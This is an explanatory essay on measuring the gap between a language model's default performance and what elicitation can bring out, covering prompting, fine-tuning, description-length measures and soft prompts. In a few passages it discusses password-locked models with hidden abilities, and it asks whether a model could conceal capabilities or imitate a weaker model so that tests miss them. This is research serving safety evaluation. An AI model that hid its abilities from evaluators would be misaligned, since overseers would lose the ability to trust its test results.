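# Measuring the gap between what a language model does by default and what it can be made to do

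## Default behaviour, capability and the gap between them

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. Given a sequence x of tokens (words or pieces of words), a model with weights θ estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p_θ(next token | x). To produce text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

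The probabilities depend on the input x as well as the weights θ, so any description of what the model does assumes some input and some rule for picking tokens. The model's default behaviour on a task is what it typically outputs under ordinary prompting, without special effort to improve the result. With the same weights, it may do much better when given a different input. Elicitation is any procedure that aims to bring out performance a model can already support, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the default score and the score under a stated elicitation method.

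The gap matters most to people who test models for dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that arguments for a system's safety often assume that a model which does not show an ability in tests probably cannot do harm with it. This assumption is weak if the tests only record default behaviour.

### An early case: asking for the steps

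Adding one sentence to the prompt revealed one of the best-known gaps. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, arithmetic word problems from the MultiArith benchmark. When asked only for the answer, the model got 17.7% right. The researchers then prompted it twice per problem. The first prompt placed "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model continued with a worked solution. The second prompt contained the question, that solution and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed with a number. Accuracy rose to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

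The weights were the same throughout, and the added sentence contains no arithmetic. It changes the text that the model writes before the answer, and each written step becomes part of the input for the next one. The wording matters, since "Abrakadabra!" in the same position gave 15.5%. Small models gained little even from the good phrasings, as one would expect if the sentence draws on an ability that only large models have.

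The size of the gap also depends on how the evaluator sets up the default. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% by default and 54.8% with step-by-step reasoning, an apparent gain of 42 points. When Kojima and colleagues changed only the phrase used to request the final answer, the default score became 54.3% and the step-by-step score 52.3%. The first default score was far worse than guessing, so it probably measured a failure to answer in the expected form.

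Current models reason in this way by default. OpenAI's o1 popularised models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with a published recipe for training them. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, such models are now a standard part of new releases. By June 2025, telling them to "Think step by step" had lost most of its effect. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 PhD-level science questions to three reasoning models, 25 times per condition, and found that the instruction changed average scores by about 3%, raising them for two models and lowering them for the third.

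Users of the newest models often cannot switch the reasoning off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets reasoning effort to "none". In Claude Fable 5.2, thinking is always on, and at medium effort and above, asking the model not to deliberate does not stop it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Mistral's reasoning models, however, leave thinking off unless the user turns it on, according to the documentation for testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Defaults therefore depend on the model and its settings, and a gap measured in 2022 cannot be assumed to hold for a model released this year.

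### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) draws an informal distinction that helps answer whether text-davinci-002 could solve MultiArith problems. A system exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the model could then succeed by looking words up.

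In this sense, the 2022 model had an ability that it did not show by default. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a capability is hidden from a party, such as a developer or an auditor, when some prompt elicits it but that party does not know the prompt. They create such cases on purpose with "password-locked" models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

Much here depends on what counts as "reasonable", which is clear only at the extremes. Between the translator and the dictionary lie prompts with a few hard words glossed, a page of grammar, or some worked examples. Kojima and colleagues found that eight worked examples with their reasoning written out took text-davinci-002 to 93.0% on MultiArith. It is unclear whether such examples remind the model of a method or teach it one. When the researchers swapped in worked examples from a different task, multiple-choice questions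 about everyday knowledge, the score fell to 27.0%, against 88.2% for matching examples in the same comparison. This could mean that the matching examples had supplied the technique, but Kojima and colleagues lean towards the view that models mostly use examples to pick up the format of the answer. The prompt is reasonable under one interpretation and unreasonable under the other, and the scores are consistent with both.

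Researchers also disagree about how many prompts have to work. For Greenblatt and colleagues, one is enough. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead defines a capability by average performance over a distribution of questions and prompts, which must stay above a baseline and hold up under small changes of wording. Kojima and colleagues tried nine phrasings that encourage reasoning, which scored from 45.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, averaging about 67%. With a threshold of 70%, the model has the capability under the first definition but not the second. The first seems better suited to assessing risk, since a person who wants a dangerous answer needs only one prompt that works. The second is closer to what an ordinary user can rely on.

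Neither definition covers an ability that appears only after a little training. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that theirs excludes capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit, and *The Master Key Hypothesis* classes an ability as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. But a short training run may elicit an ability the model already has, so researchers also need a way to tell whether training elicited an existing ability or taught a new one.

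### Score gaps and distances

Much of the argument over "reasonable" prompts is easier to handle if evaluators record how much they supplied. A gap can be stated as a difference in score, meaning how far performance rises with a given method. It can also be stated as a distance, which is the least someone must supply to reach a given score, counted in tokens, trained parameters, examples, samples or bits. On a graph of score against amount supplied, the difference in score is measured vertically and the distance horizontally.

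On MultiArith, eight worked examples raised the score by 75.3 points over the default. Two were enough to reach 80%, and that was the smallest number Kojima and colleagues tried. Whether four were enough to reach 90% depended on the examples, since one set scored 90.5% and another 89.2%. The kind of material mattered more than the amount. With eight examples that gave answers without reasoning, the model scored only 33.8%. Anyone reporting the distance to a target therefore has to state the unit and the kind of material being counted.

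Score differences are easier to obtain, and they can appear without giving the model any help with the task. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tests the same model's knowledge of grammar by reading the probabilities it assigns and by asking it questions in a prompt. For the best-resourced languages, the direct reading was more accurate by 0.473 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and by 0.070 in the 27-billion-parameter version. An evaluator who only asked questions would have badly underrated the small model's knowledge of grammar.

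A raw difference is hard to compare across tasks, because 30 points may be nearly all of the available improvement on one test and a small part of it on another. Researchers therefore often report gap recovery, the share of the gap between the default score and some reference score that a method closes:

gap recovery = (method score − default score) / (reference score − default score)

Suppose a model scores 20% by default, 50% with a new prompt, and 80% in the reference condition. The prompt has recovered (50 − 20) / (80 − 20), or half, of the gap. This fraction is 1 for a method that reaches the reference score, 0 for one that leaves the default score unchanged, and negative for one that lowers it.

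The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the choice of reference score. With eight worked examples as the reference on MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" recovers (78.7 − 17.7) / (93.0 − 17.7), or about 81% of the gap. On GSM8K, where the eight examples score 48.7%, it recovers 79%. But Kojima and colleagues also combined the sentence with the eight examples and reached 51.5%. Against that reference, recovery drops to 74%, though the method and its score are unchanged. Nobody knows the highest score an ordinary model could reach, so 100% recovery means only that a method has matched the best result available. When researchers have hidden an ability themselves, they at least know how well the model did before they hid it.

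### What an evaluator can supply

Which methods are open to an evaluator depends on access. It helps to draw the boundary of the model first. If one takes the model to be its weights alone, as Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, suggests as one option, then a prompt or a tool's output is simply more input, while fine-tuning produces a different model. The main methods, from least access to most, are these:

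- Text prompting requires only the ability to send text and read the reply. The evaluator rewords the question, adds instructions or examples, or samples several answers and keeps the best. Vendors can narrow even this: Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests in which the user writes the opening of the model's reply.
- A scaffold requires the same text access plus software of the evaluator's own. The software feeds the model's outputs back to it, runs its code or gives it tools, so that it can work over many steps.
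- A soft prompt is a short run of input vectors that need not correspond to any words. The evaluator adjusts them by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly makes the small change which most reduces the error. This requires gradients computed through the model, though its weights stay fixed.
- Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so that the model becomes more likely to produce a set of example answers. It requires permission to train the model and some good answers to train it on.
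- Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a cheaper form of fine-tuning. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable values in place of 16.8 million.
- Reinforcement learning also changes weights, with or without adapters. The model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The evaluator has to be able to judge answers but need not be able to write them.

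The order is rough, since a company may let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. Techniques that need less access also don't always have smaller effects. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists only techniques that leave the weights unchanged, including prompts, tools, scaffolds and choosing the best of several answers, and cites research that found elicitation gains comparable to those from using five to twenty times more training compute.

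### What success and failure prove

Suppose a method supplies an amount c of something, such as a number of added words, and the model then scores s. Its capability is then at least s, and its distance to s is at most c. One such result is enough to establish both bounds, because they require only that some way of reaching s with c exists. Later attempts can only tighten them. For example, adding the five words "Let's think step by step" is enough to pass 75% on MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues also tried the single word "First," and got 77.3%, so the distance to 75%, counted in added words, is at most one.

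A failed attempt doesn't prove that an ability is absent, or that it lies further away than c. Proving that would require showing that no input of that size works, and there are too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different prompts of just twenty tokens. Some past tests have badly underestimated models. In an early cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. Barnett and Thiergart report that with a new scaffold, Project Naptime, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

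Training the model does not remove the difficulty. Reinforcement learning can only reward good answers the model produces, and the model may never produce one. Supervised fine-tuning can fail for what Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls boring reasons: there may be too few examples, or the model may do best with an inhuman strategy that human demonstrations do not contain.

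The lower bound holds only if the model succeeds reliably across many questions, since a program that emits random tokens will sometimes produce the right answer, and only if the input did not contain the solution. It also applies only to the kind of task tested. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but that real attacks do not come from a standard set.

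Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to elicit an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. This seems right for a single failed attempt. A long and varied search that finds nothing should count for more. How much more depends on how often the same search finds abilities the model is known to have. This assumes that the model is not hiding anything. Mahran proves, for an idealised model of testing, that no behavioural test can distinguish an exact imitation of a weaker model from the weaker model. Further prompting therefore adds no evidence if the imitation is exact for every prompt.

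## Formal measures of distance in bits

Prompts, training examples and adapters are measured in different units, so the distances they cover are hard to compare. Information theory offers a common unit, the bit, which is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Every text, dataset or set of weights has a length in bits. Two frameworks from 2026 build on this. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, with or without access to a model. Excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits a model absorbs from labelled examples as it learns a task.

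### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, set out to make an old claim precise: that language models learn nearly everything in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and that later stages only bring it to the surface. They begin with a task T, which has four parts: a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a function S(x, y) that grades output y for input x. For school mathematics, p is a distribution over word problems, and S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average grade:

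score_T(P) = E_{x∼p}[S(x, P(x))]

The complexity of the task at level δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

This program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of word problems it must include whatever it needs to parse English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so C(T_90%) is presumably very large. Conditional task complexity, C(T_δ | θ), has the same definition except that the program may also read a model's weights θ, which do not count towards its length. Such a program may be little more than a prompt and the code to run the model. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

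I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Suppose the shortest stand-alone program for a task is 10 billion bits long, and the shortest one with access to the model's weights is 5,000 bits long. The model then contains just under 10 billion bits of information about the task, and the remaining distance is 5,000 bits. This remaining distance, the conditional complexity, matters more for elicitation because a model can contain a lot of information about a task and still be far from doing it.

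Conditional complexity also puts different methods on one scale, because a program can contain a prompt, some training examples or the weights of an adapter. The French–English dictionary that Greenblatt and colleagues ruled out as an unreasonable prompt would count as a long program. That program would be shorter for a model that already predicts most of the entries, since it could use the model to compress them. On this view, elicitation and teaching differ in degree. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, and they see no principled way to pick the b at which adaptation stops being superficial.

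### Why only upper bounds are available

No algorithm can compute task complexity for every task, because it would then also compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and halts. Printing a fixed string is itself a task, with one empty input and a grade of 1 only for that string. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general. Suppose a program could compute it. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, stop at the first with complexity above some huge number N, and print it. But that program would be much shorter than N bits, so the string's complexity would be below N, which is a contradiction.

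Upper bounds are easier to establish than lower bounds, since the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper bound. Lower bounds are limited by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. For any formal system there is a constant L such that no proof in the system can show that a particular string has complexity above L, even though nearly all strings have close to the maximum complexity for their length. On typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits. A proof that a dangerous ability lies a million bits away from some model would therefore be surprising.

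The information I(T_δ; θ) is even harder to estimate. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can search for short programs that use a model, but they have no good way to find the shortest program that doesn't use one. Subtracting one upper bound from another gives an estimate that could be too high or too low.

The choice of programming language also affects the measured complexity, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so the two complexities differ by at most about the length of an interpreter. That length does not depend on the task, but it can be large compared with a short program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and treat all its libraries as part of the machine, so they don't count them toward program length. Their scripts alone, without data or adapter weights, take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, so a difference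 of a few thousand bits may reflect how someone wrote the code. They also point out that one could cheat by moving a whole solution into a library.

A more serious limitation for safety work is that only the length of the finished program counts. A twenty-word prompt that took a year to find counts the same as one of equal length that somebody guessed, and the program may run for any amount of time. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, reached superhuman strength without any human games to learn from. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe. A short program could therefore contain both, repeat the training and then play at superhuman level. This makes C(T_δ) small, and I(T_δ; θ) for the finished weights must be small too, even though anyone who receives the weights avoids an enormous computation.

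Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that if I(T_δ; θ) is low for an unsafe task, releasing the weights does not make the task easier. The AlphaZero case suggests that this fails when computing power is limited, as it always is. Finzi and colleagues build a time limit into their measure, epiplexity. Among programs that finish within the limit, they find the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. Epiplexity is the length of that program. They designed it for comparing datasets, but a similar limit would make task complexity a better guide to what someone could do in practice.

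### Sending labels instead of weights

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) count the bits that a model absorbs from its training labels in order to tell whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches one. A label is the desired answer to an input. If the model gives the correct label probability q, its loss on that example is −log₂ q bits, which is 2 bits when q is 1/4, 1 bit when q is 1/2, and close to 0 when q is near 1. The loss is also the length of the message needed to send someone the label, if sender and receiver both build their code from the model's probabilities.

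Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it. Sending the weights could take billions of bits. But Bob already has the original model and the training inputs, and the two have agreed on every detail of the training procedure, so Alice sends only the labels. She encodes the first one using the original model's probabilities. Bob's copy gives the same probabilities, so he can decode it. Both then train on that example and get identical updated models, which they use to encode and decode the second label. As the models improve, the messages get shorter. By the end Bob can reconstruct Alice's model exactly. Further passes over the data add nothing to the message, because Bob can repeat them himself.

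Statisticians call this prequential coding. Blier and Ollivier applied it to neural networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), where they compressed the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of their original size. Write θ_{i−1} for the weights just before the update on example i. The total message length is then the sum of the losses ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i). Some of those bits would be necessary even with the finished model, which is not certain of every label either. Donoway and colleagues estimate this part as n times L_test(θ*), the final weights' average loss on fresh examples. EDL is what remains:

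EDL = Σ_{i=1}^{n} ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ*)

On a graph of loss against examples seen, this is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

Alice's message is almost a program in the sense of task complexity. Together with the inputs and the training code, it is a complete set of instructions for turning θ into the fine-tuned model. An upper bound on C(T_δ | θ) therefore has to include the whole message, not just the EDL.

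### The same start and end at different cost

Suppose a model's losses on five successive labels are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, and its final test loss is 0.2. The message takes 4.0 bits. Encoding the same labels with the finished model would take 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 bit, so the EDL is 3.0 bits. Another model also starts at 2.0 and ends at 0.2, but its losses fall evenly over ten examples. Its message takes 11.0 bits, and encoding the labels with the finished model would take 2.0, so the EDL is 9.0 bits. The number of examples does not explain the difference, because five more labels at 0.2 bits each would add 1.0 bit to both the first model's message and the finished model's encoding, leaving the EDL at 3.0.

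Someone who compared only the scores before and after training could not tell these cases apart. Donoway and colleagues associate the cheap one with elicitation and the expensive one with teaching. Their criterion also looks at how EDL per example changes with the size of the dataset: in elicitation it falls as examples are added, while in teaching it may rise first. The two sequences behave in roughly this way if the test loss at each point equals the next loss in the sequence:

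| Examples | Fast learner: EDL per example | Fast learner: test loss | Slow learner: EDL per example | Slow learner: test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.2 |

After five examples both models have absorbed 3.0 bits, but the slow one is only about halfway. EDL therefore means little unless the loss reached is also given. It is zero both for a model that learns nothing, with its loss stuck at 2.0, and for one that could already do the task perfectly.

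An older measure avoids this problem by fixing the target in advance. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, define surplus description length (SDL) as the total expected loss above a tolerance ε, over an endless supply of examples:

SDL = Σ_{i=1}^{∞} max(0, L_i − ε)

Here L_i is the expected loss at step i. With ε = 0.2, the two learners need 3.0 and 9.0 bits. If the slow learner's data ran out after five examples, the result would be "more than 7.0 bits", which is more useful than an EDL of 3.0. Whitney and colleagues show that measures without a target can mislead in practice. They compared several ways of representing MNIST images by how easily a small network could learn the labels. With 60 examples, features from a network trained on MNIST itself gave the shortest message. With 31,936, features from a network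 trained on photographs gave the shortest, less than half as long as the message for the MNIST-trained features.

SDL is closer to a distance as the previous section defined it, but EDL is easier to obtain because it needs only a training log and a test set. Donoway and colleagues restate SDL as a finite sum that uses the best achievable loss L* in place of a chosen tolerance, and prove that EDL per example approaches SDL per example as n grows. The definitions give EDL − SDL = n(L* − L_test(θ*)), so the difference per example is L* − L_test(θ*). The printed theorem has an extra factor of n. The total difference can keep growing even as the difference per example shrinks.

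### Toy models of learning

Donoway and colleagues use simplified cases to show what EDL responds to. If labels are random, there is nothing to learn. With four equally likely labels, a model that spreads its probability evenly needs 2 bits for each label, or 200 bits for a hundred. The finished model would need 200 bits for another hundred, so the EDL is zero. Shuffling the labels is therefore a useful check on an experiment, since a clearly positive EDL means that the model found some regularity, though it may be a trivial one. A language model that starts by giving some probability to every word in its vocabulary will have an EDL of a few bits just from learning that the answers are always A, B, C or D.

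The result of zero also assumes that memorisation does not make the model overconfident on new inputs. If many further passes over the random labels do make it overconfident and raise its test loss to 3 bits, the EDL is 200 − 300 = −100 bits.

A single example can greatly improve a model's predictions if it shows which rule applies. A model might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which kind of answer the user wants. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally likely, and on every input each rule predicts a different one of eight labels. The first label takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode and eliminates all but one rule. Each later label then takes 3 fewer bits than it would have without that example. In this simplest case of elicitation, a small amount of information, supplied once, improves predictions across the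 whole task.

The general version of this result assumes that exactly one of m rules fits the observed label and that every possible label is predicted by equally many rules. Both conditions can hold only if there are as many labels as rules. With eight rules and a yes-or-no label, a "yes" that only one rule predicts does take 3 bits to encode, but it should occur only one time in eight, and the label carries about 0.54 bits on average. Donoway and colleagues also write that a label can share more information with the rule than the label's own entropy (its average information content), which is impossible. A single surprising yes-or-no answer can carry more than one bit, but the average over answers cannot.

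Teaching looks different when a task has many separate parts. Suppose it involves K concepts, each example illustrates one of them at random, and a label costs Δ extra bits if its concept is new to the model. The expected EDL after n examples is approximately

EDL ≈ KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and Δ = 1, the formula above gives an EDL of about 0.5 bits after 10 examples, 26 after 100 and 96 after 500, with a ceiling of 100. Early examples add little because they rarely repeat a concept. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79K, or 179 examples, when 83% of the concepts have appeared. The printed proposition has EDL accelerating near K ln K, which is 461 examples here. Under the formula, however, total EDL accelerates only until n = K, or 100 examples, and has nearly levelled off by 461.

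Rare concepts have little effect on such averages. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of inputs lowers the expected loss by only 0.05 bits per example. An evaluator worried about a rare and dangerous kind of question should therefore define the task to include only questions of that kind.

Teaching can look like elicitation because models often learn the format of an answer long before they learn how to find it. Suppose the format adds 2 bits per example to the loss at first, falling evenly to zero over 10 examples, and the substance adds 4 bits, falling evenly to zero over 1,000. EDL per example is then about 1.1 bits after 10 examples, 0.3 after 100 and 2.0 after 1,000. The first two figures alone show the falling pattern of elicitation, even though nearly all the learning is still to come. The printed formula for the earliest phase gives about twice the correct value because it leaves out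 the fall in loss during the first pass. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

### Dependence on the training procedure

EDL is non-negative on average under certain conditions. The training examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and the test set must be a separate sample from the same distribution. Training must also be "population-monotonic", which means that no step raises the expected loss on that distribution. With L for this loss, the average is

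E[EDL] = Σ_{i=1}^{n} E[L(θ_{i−1}) − L(θ*)]

and no term in the sum can be negative. The average EDL also equals n times the gap between the mean loss during the first pass and the final loss. One printed version of that identity has θ_{i−1} where the final weights θ* belong, though the appendix has it right.

A single run can still have a slightly negative EDL by chance. A large learning rate or excessive training can make the last condition fail. If the fast learner above trained for too long and ended with a test loss of 1.0, its EDL would be 4.0 − 5.0 = −1.0 bit.

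Even when the conditions hold, EDL depends on how the model is trained. With a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, the same model may improve more slowly on the same examples and so need more bits to encode their labels. The fast and slow sequences could even come from one model under two training procedures. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, since procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information, and advise holding the procedure fixed when comparing models. A run that takes many bits therefore does not show an evaluator that the model lacked an ability, because a better procedure might have brought it out with a third of the bits.

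### What the theory leaves open

Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as information absorbed into a model's parameters, although the bits Alice sends encode labels and do not directly describe the weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examine how label bits relate to information in the weights for a closely related quantity, the regret, which subtracts the final model's loss on the training labels instead of its test loss. They prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured against the distribution of weights that the training procedure tends to produce. The proof requires the final model to give the training labels at least as much probability as one could infer for them from the weights. Underfitting or strong memorisation can break this condition. Of the 99 image classifiers they trained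 on the CIFAR-100 dataset, three badly underfitted ones had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on a description length because a length is never negative.

Others make the same step more informally. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) offers the intuition that the loss above the final level represents the bits used to describe the model. Finzi and colleagues call the corresponding area under the loss curve a heuristic. Their more rigorous alternative, which tracks how far a student model's predictions differ from a teacher's, usually gives smaller values but often ranks datasets similarly. It seems safest to treat EDL as a measure of how much prediction improved during training and to leave open how many bits the weights store.

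These theorems don't prove that a latent ability must have a low EDL, or that a low EDL must come from a latent ability. A model could learn a new convention, such as answering "blue" to every question, with an EDL of only a few bits. The link between EDL and the two kinds of learning rests on toy models with straight-line learning curves and equally difficult concepts. Whether real models follow the same patterns has to be tested by experiment, and Donoway and colleagues report experiments that support this. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, so Alice would have no fixed list of labels to send.

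## Experiments that optimise the input: soft prompts and conditional distance

Soft prompts leave the weights unchanged, which makes them appealing for studying what a model can do with a given set of weights. But the input is no longer text, so it takes some work to establish what we can conclude from the model's response to a few optimised vectors.

### Training a soft prompt

A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector of d numbers, called its embedding. All later layers work on vectors, including vectors that are not in the table. A soft prompt of n tokens is an array P of n × d adjustable numbers that takes the place of n embeddings. Lester and colleagues proposed it in 2021 as a cheap alternative to fine-tuning. The training loop is short:

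1. Take an example with an input x and a desired continuation y, and insert P among the embeddings, usually ahead of x.
2. Run the model and compute the loss, −log p_θ(y | P, x).
3. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each of the n × d numbers changed slightly.
4. Move P a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, leave θ as it is, and repeat with new examples.

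Ideally the loop ends at the prompt with the lowest average loss:

P* = argmin_P E[−log p_θ(y | P, x)]

The same P has to work for every input, including test inputs that were not in the training data, so it usually cannot just contain the answers.

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposed this loop as a way to test models for latent abilities, partly because a strong model might conceal what it can do. Nordby argues that a model trained by gradient descent cannot hide its workings from a soft prompt, because gradient descent trains the prompt too. This seems too strong. Training a model adjusts all of its weights over a very long run, whereas training a soft prompt adjusts only a few input vectors and can get stuck even when a good prompt exists.

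### Conditional distance and saturation

Lester and colleagues had noticed that larger models tended to need fewer soft tokens to learn a task. Nordby turned the count into a measure. For a model M, task data D and a loss threshold T, the conditional distance is the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the loss down to the threshold:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

Here L(M, D, n) is the loss with the best soft prompt of n tokens. If one token is enough to produce the behaviour, the behaviour is "natural" to the model in Nordby's terms. If it takes many tokens, the behaviour is distant, and if no number is enough, it may be impossible to produce through the model's input. Training may miss the best prompt, so a measured distance is an upper bound on the true distance.

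Many tasks have no obvious threshold. For these Nordby uses conditional saturation, the number of tokens at which one more would lower the loss by no more than a small amount ε:

S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε }

This is the intended form, but the printed formula reverses the subtraction to L(M, D, n + 1) − L(M, D, n). Loss normally falls as the prompt grows, so that difference is negative and the smallest n would satisfy the condition on almost any task. Even the corrected formula stops at the first flat or rising step. In one of the experiments below, the loss was 2.310 with no prompt, 2.342 with one token and 2.285 with 64, so the formula would place saturation at zero tokens. In practice, Nordby trained prompts of a few sizes and looked for where the loss levelled off.

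Some tasks need a prompt that varies with the situation. A database of chess games includes weak and strong players, and a single prompt trained on all of them would make the model imitate the mixture. Nordby therefore generates the prompt from conditions, in this case the two players' Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength). Each soft token has its own small neural network, which takes the ratings and outputs the token's vector. Training adjusts these networks instead of the vectors. An evaluator can then enter two high ratings to get a prompt for strong play. The token count does not include the networks, although each has over 128 times as many adjustable numbers as the vector it produces.

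### Results on small models

Nordby ran all the experiments on one consumer graphics card. Most used three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and one used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion. The table gives losses on data held back from training, for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model unless otherwise noted. By the usual convention these are natural-log losses, so a loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) for the correct token.

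| Task | 0 soft tokens | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction, the Pile | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Ordinary prediction, RedPajama | 3.00 | 3.01 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Repeating a 1-token string | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating a 5-token string | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.0236 |
| Repeating a 9-token string | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
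| Predicting 8 tokens ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Undoing chat tuning (TinyLlama) | 2.334 | 2.354 | 2.307 | 2.296 | 2.294 |
| Pathfinding on a grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Chess moves (160m model) | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Ordinary text prediction serves as a control. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so a soft prompt should hardly help them predict it. A large improvement would have suggested that a model was predicting worse than it could, but Nordby found none. Even a 64-token prompt barely adapted the model to RedPajama, a different collection of web text.

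The repetition rows show how to read off a distance. In the one-token case, a single soft token cuts the loss from 19.8 to 0.158, so the distance is one for a threshold of 1. For a threshold of 0.001 it is at most four, because four tokens give a loss of 0.0003 and Nordby did not try two or three. The 70-million-parameter model has a loss of 1.81 with one token and 0.0004 with four, so its distance is also at most four for a threshold of 1. The starting loss of 19.8 means little by itself, because without a prompt nothing specifies which string the model should repeat.

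The nine-token string ("the great and terrible meowster jones") gets below a loss of 1 with 16 soft tokens, while the five-token string ("meowster jones") needs 64. By this measure the shorter string is further away, which is hard to believe. Nordby attributes the result to unstable training and expects better settings and more computing power to remove it.

The results for predicting eight tokens ahead show that saturation can't be interpreted without the loss at which it occurs. The 410-million-parameter model gets nearly all its improvement from the first soft token, which Nordby interprets as a sign that larger models need fewer tokens to specify the task. But its loss stays above 7, and the smallest model's loss ends at 9.75, while guessing uniformly over Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give 10.8. The sample predictions include a comma, "The" and "a", and Nordby suspects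 that the prompt just makes common tokens more likely. A curve can level off early because the task is easy or because the model can barely do it, and EDL is ambiguous in the same way when reported without the final loss.

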